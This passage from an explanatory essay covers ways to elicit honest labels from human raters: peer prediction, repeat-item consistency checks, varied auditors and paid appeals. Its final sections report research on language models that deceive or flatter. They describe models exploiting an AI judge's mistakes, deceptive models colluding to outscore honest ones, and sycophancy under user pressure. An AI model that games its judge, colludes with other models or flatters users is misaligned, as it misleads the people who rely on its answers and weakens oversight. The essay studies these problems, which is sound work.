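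*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the conditions the proof requires: people start from the same beliefs, form their impressions independently given the facts, and are very numerous. Labelling projects often buy only one to five labels per item, and Dasgupta and Ghosh consider a large group infeasible for crowd work because every extra label costs money. A later version works with small groups, but raters can then earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Lehmann observes that the two questions would make it easy to check whether people start from the same beliefs, but that no study has reported doing so.

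Dishonest equilibria can also score as well as honesty. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that on yes/no questions the score is the same if everybody reports the opposite of what they believe. They also show that a group scores zero if all its members give the same answer and confidently predict this. Raters who had all learned the same quirk would score zero by following it. This is better than output agreement, which would give them full marks, but it gives the group little incentive to return to honesty.

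### Asking the same rater twice

A self-consistency check needs neither an auditor nor other raters. Liu and colleagues propose showing some items to a rater twice, at different points in the work, and counting how often the two labels agree. Someone who flips a coin both times agrees with themselves half the time. A careful rater agrees with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) measures how much even careful judgement wavers. If the rater treats a share η of the items with care, the expected agreement is

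η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful on every item can expect 95%, and one who is careful on 80% of the items can expect 86%.

This test does not penalize a pharmacist for disagreeing with an engineer about doses. The test also needs fewer items than an expert audit. In the formula for agreement with an expert, the rater's effort counts only in proportion to c, the rater's similarity to the expert, whereas in this test 1 − δ replaces c. For a rater with a c of 0.2, an expert would have to inspect at least 20 times as many items to estimate effort equally well. The employer must pay for the second labels, but 100 repeats in a batch of 1,000 should cost much less than an expert's time.

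A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves 100% of the time when shown the same pair twice, which is better than any careful rater can expect. So will one who always follows the auditor's quirk, or who remembers their earlier choice. The model of Liu and colleagues excludes such raters, because in it careless raters only choose at random. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time would expose a rater who always picks the first one, but not one who goes by length.

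The employer also has to know δ. Suppose careful raters on a difficult project have a δ of 0.3 and so agree with themselves 85% of the time. An employer who assumes 0.1 would conclude they were careful on only 78% of the items.

Liu and colleagues would use the result to set pay. That seems riskier than using it quietly to find people who click at random, because raters who learn that they are paid for consistency have a reason to adopt a fixed rule.

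### Changing the audit itself

An employer who keeps human auditors can make them harder to predict by having several share the work. Suppose there are three auditors, and only one has the quirk of flagging most safe responses about medicines. If raters can't tell who will check an item, the chance that a safe response about medicines gets flagged is the average of 60%, 5% and 5%, or about 23%. A rater who is sure that such a response is safe now does best to say so. When the auditor with the quirk checked everything, the rater did best to call all these responses unsafe. Some bias remains, because raters still do best to say "unsafe" once they think the chance that a response is unsafe is above about 37%, rather than one half. Each item still gets only one check, so the employer pays nothing extra.

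Having all three auditors judge every checked item and taking the majority's answer would work better. If the auditors judge independently, the majority would flag a safe response about medicines only about 6% of the time. But this triples the cost, and both arrangements depend on the auditors having different quirks. They may not, since many errors in the database benchmarks survived more than one human check.

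Auditors can also judge items without seeing the rater's label. Whoever writes an answer key does so before the rater labels the item, but a reviewer of finished work usually sees what the rater chose. Suppose such a reviewer accepts the label half of the time and judges independently otherwise. The agreement score of a rater who flips a coin rises from 50% to 75%, and that of a careful rater rises from 80% to 90%. The gap between them halves, and the employer needs nearly three times as many checks to tell them apart.

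The evidence that people accept the labels they see is indirect. Wu's participants missed most of the secret changes to their own choices, and the lone reviewer of image labels let some wrong ones pass. Neither result comes from a comparison with auditors who couldn't see the label. Judging without the label also takes longer, since the auditor has to do the whole task.

Appeals can correct the key. If 500 raters answer a gold question whose key is wrong, and 95% of them give the right answer, the error lowers the scores of about 475 people. One successful appeal can fix all of those scores, but the person who appeals gains only one point. An employer who wants appeals should therefore pay for them. If an appeal takes ten minutes of a $15-an-hour rater's time, that time is worth $2.50, so a $10 reward for a successful appeal makes it worth trying whenever the rater thinks it has more than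 a one-in-four chance of succeeding.

*Humanity's Last Exam* offers some evidence that replies help. In some subjects, its estimated disagreement rate was lower when several reviewers looked at each question and the question's author could respond than when one expert's dissent was enough to count as disagreement. The comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much the replies contributed. The circle puzzle also shows why somebody other than the key's author should decide appeals. A question setter who is sure the answer is 3 may well reject the appeal, and a vote among raters might too.

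Liu and colleagues stress that careful people can legitimately prefer different answers, so some disagreements contain no error to correct. In those cases, an employer can keep every label instead of reducing them to one. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, a reward model trained on all the labels should score it about 0.4 points higher than the other. If the employer keeps only the majority's choice, the model is trained as if every rater preferred that answer, and the comparison doesn't limit how large the gap between the two scores can grow.

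Keeping disagreement in the labels also gives the employer less reason to punish it. When experts split on a question, the answer key can accept both answers, as Appen's platform allows, and raters then gain nothing on that question by guessing which one the auditor prefers. But a split between honest raters and raters who have learned the auditor's quirks looks the same as a difference of opinion, so somebody still has to investigate why raters disagree.

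### Peer prediction for language models

AI developers face a version of the same problem when they use one model to judge another, since the judged model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the January paper behind the circle puzzle, replaces the judge's verdict with peer prediction. A model called the expert estimates how likely a second model is to give a particular answer, first without help and then after reading a third model's answer. The third model's score is

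ln(probability with help) − ln(probability without help).

If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, it scores about 0.69. The expert never says which answer is right. The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict other people's answers, including their mistakes. For example, someone who knows that the circle turns four times can guess that others will say three.

Qiu and his co-authors trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than guessing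 against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

The results were much weaker in some subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 across areas of science and mathematics, but 0.33 in other subjects. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the less accurate models tended to score higher. In one test on individual answers, the larger experts, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gave scores that correlated negatively with correctness. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters did better than any of the peer-prediction experts.

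Qiu and colleagues advise developers to choose the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. That makes sense, but it means relying on an answer key again, and errors in the key could lead developers to pick the wrong expert.

Their theorems also don't cover collusion. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A much smaller expert performed better. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of models to discourage collusion, though in the slides they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

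Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. They took 64 responses from the same model to each true/false question, treated them as a crowd, and rewarded answers that were more common than the crowd had predicted. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, even though the training didn't use an answer key.

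The method did not transfer well to other models. On the same test, three of four showed no significant improvement, and the researchers had to pick the fourth one's best version by hand, using the correct answers. Ordinary training on examples with known answers worked slightly better with about one eightieth of the computation. Since all 64 responses come from one model, the reward can at best bring out what that model has already learned, including its mistakes.

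The theory was also a poor guide to which scoring rule would work. A version of the truth serum whose proof covers small groups didn't significantly reduce sycophancy. The Peer Truth Serum, which has the weakest guarantee of the methods tested, worked about as well as Prelec's original. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters, but they ran each version only once, on one set of questions.
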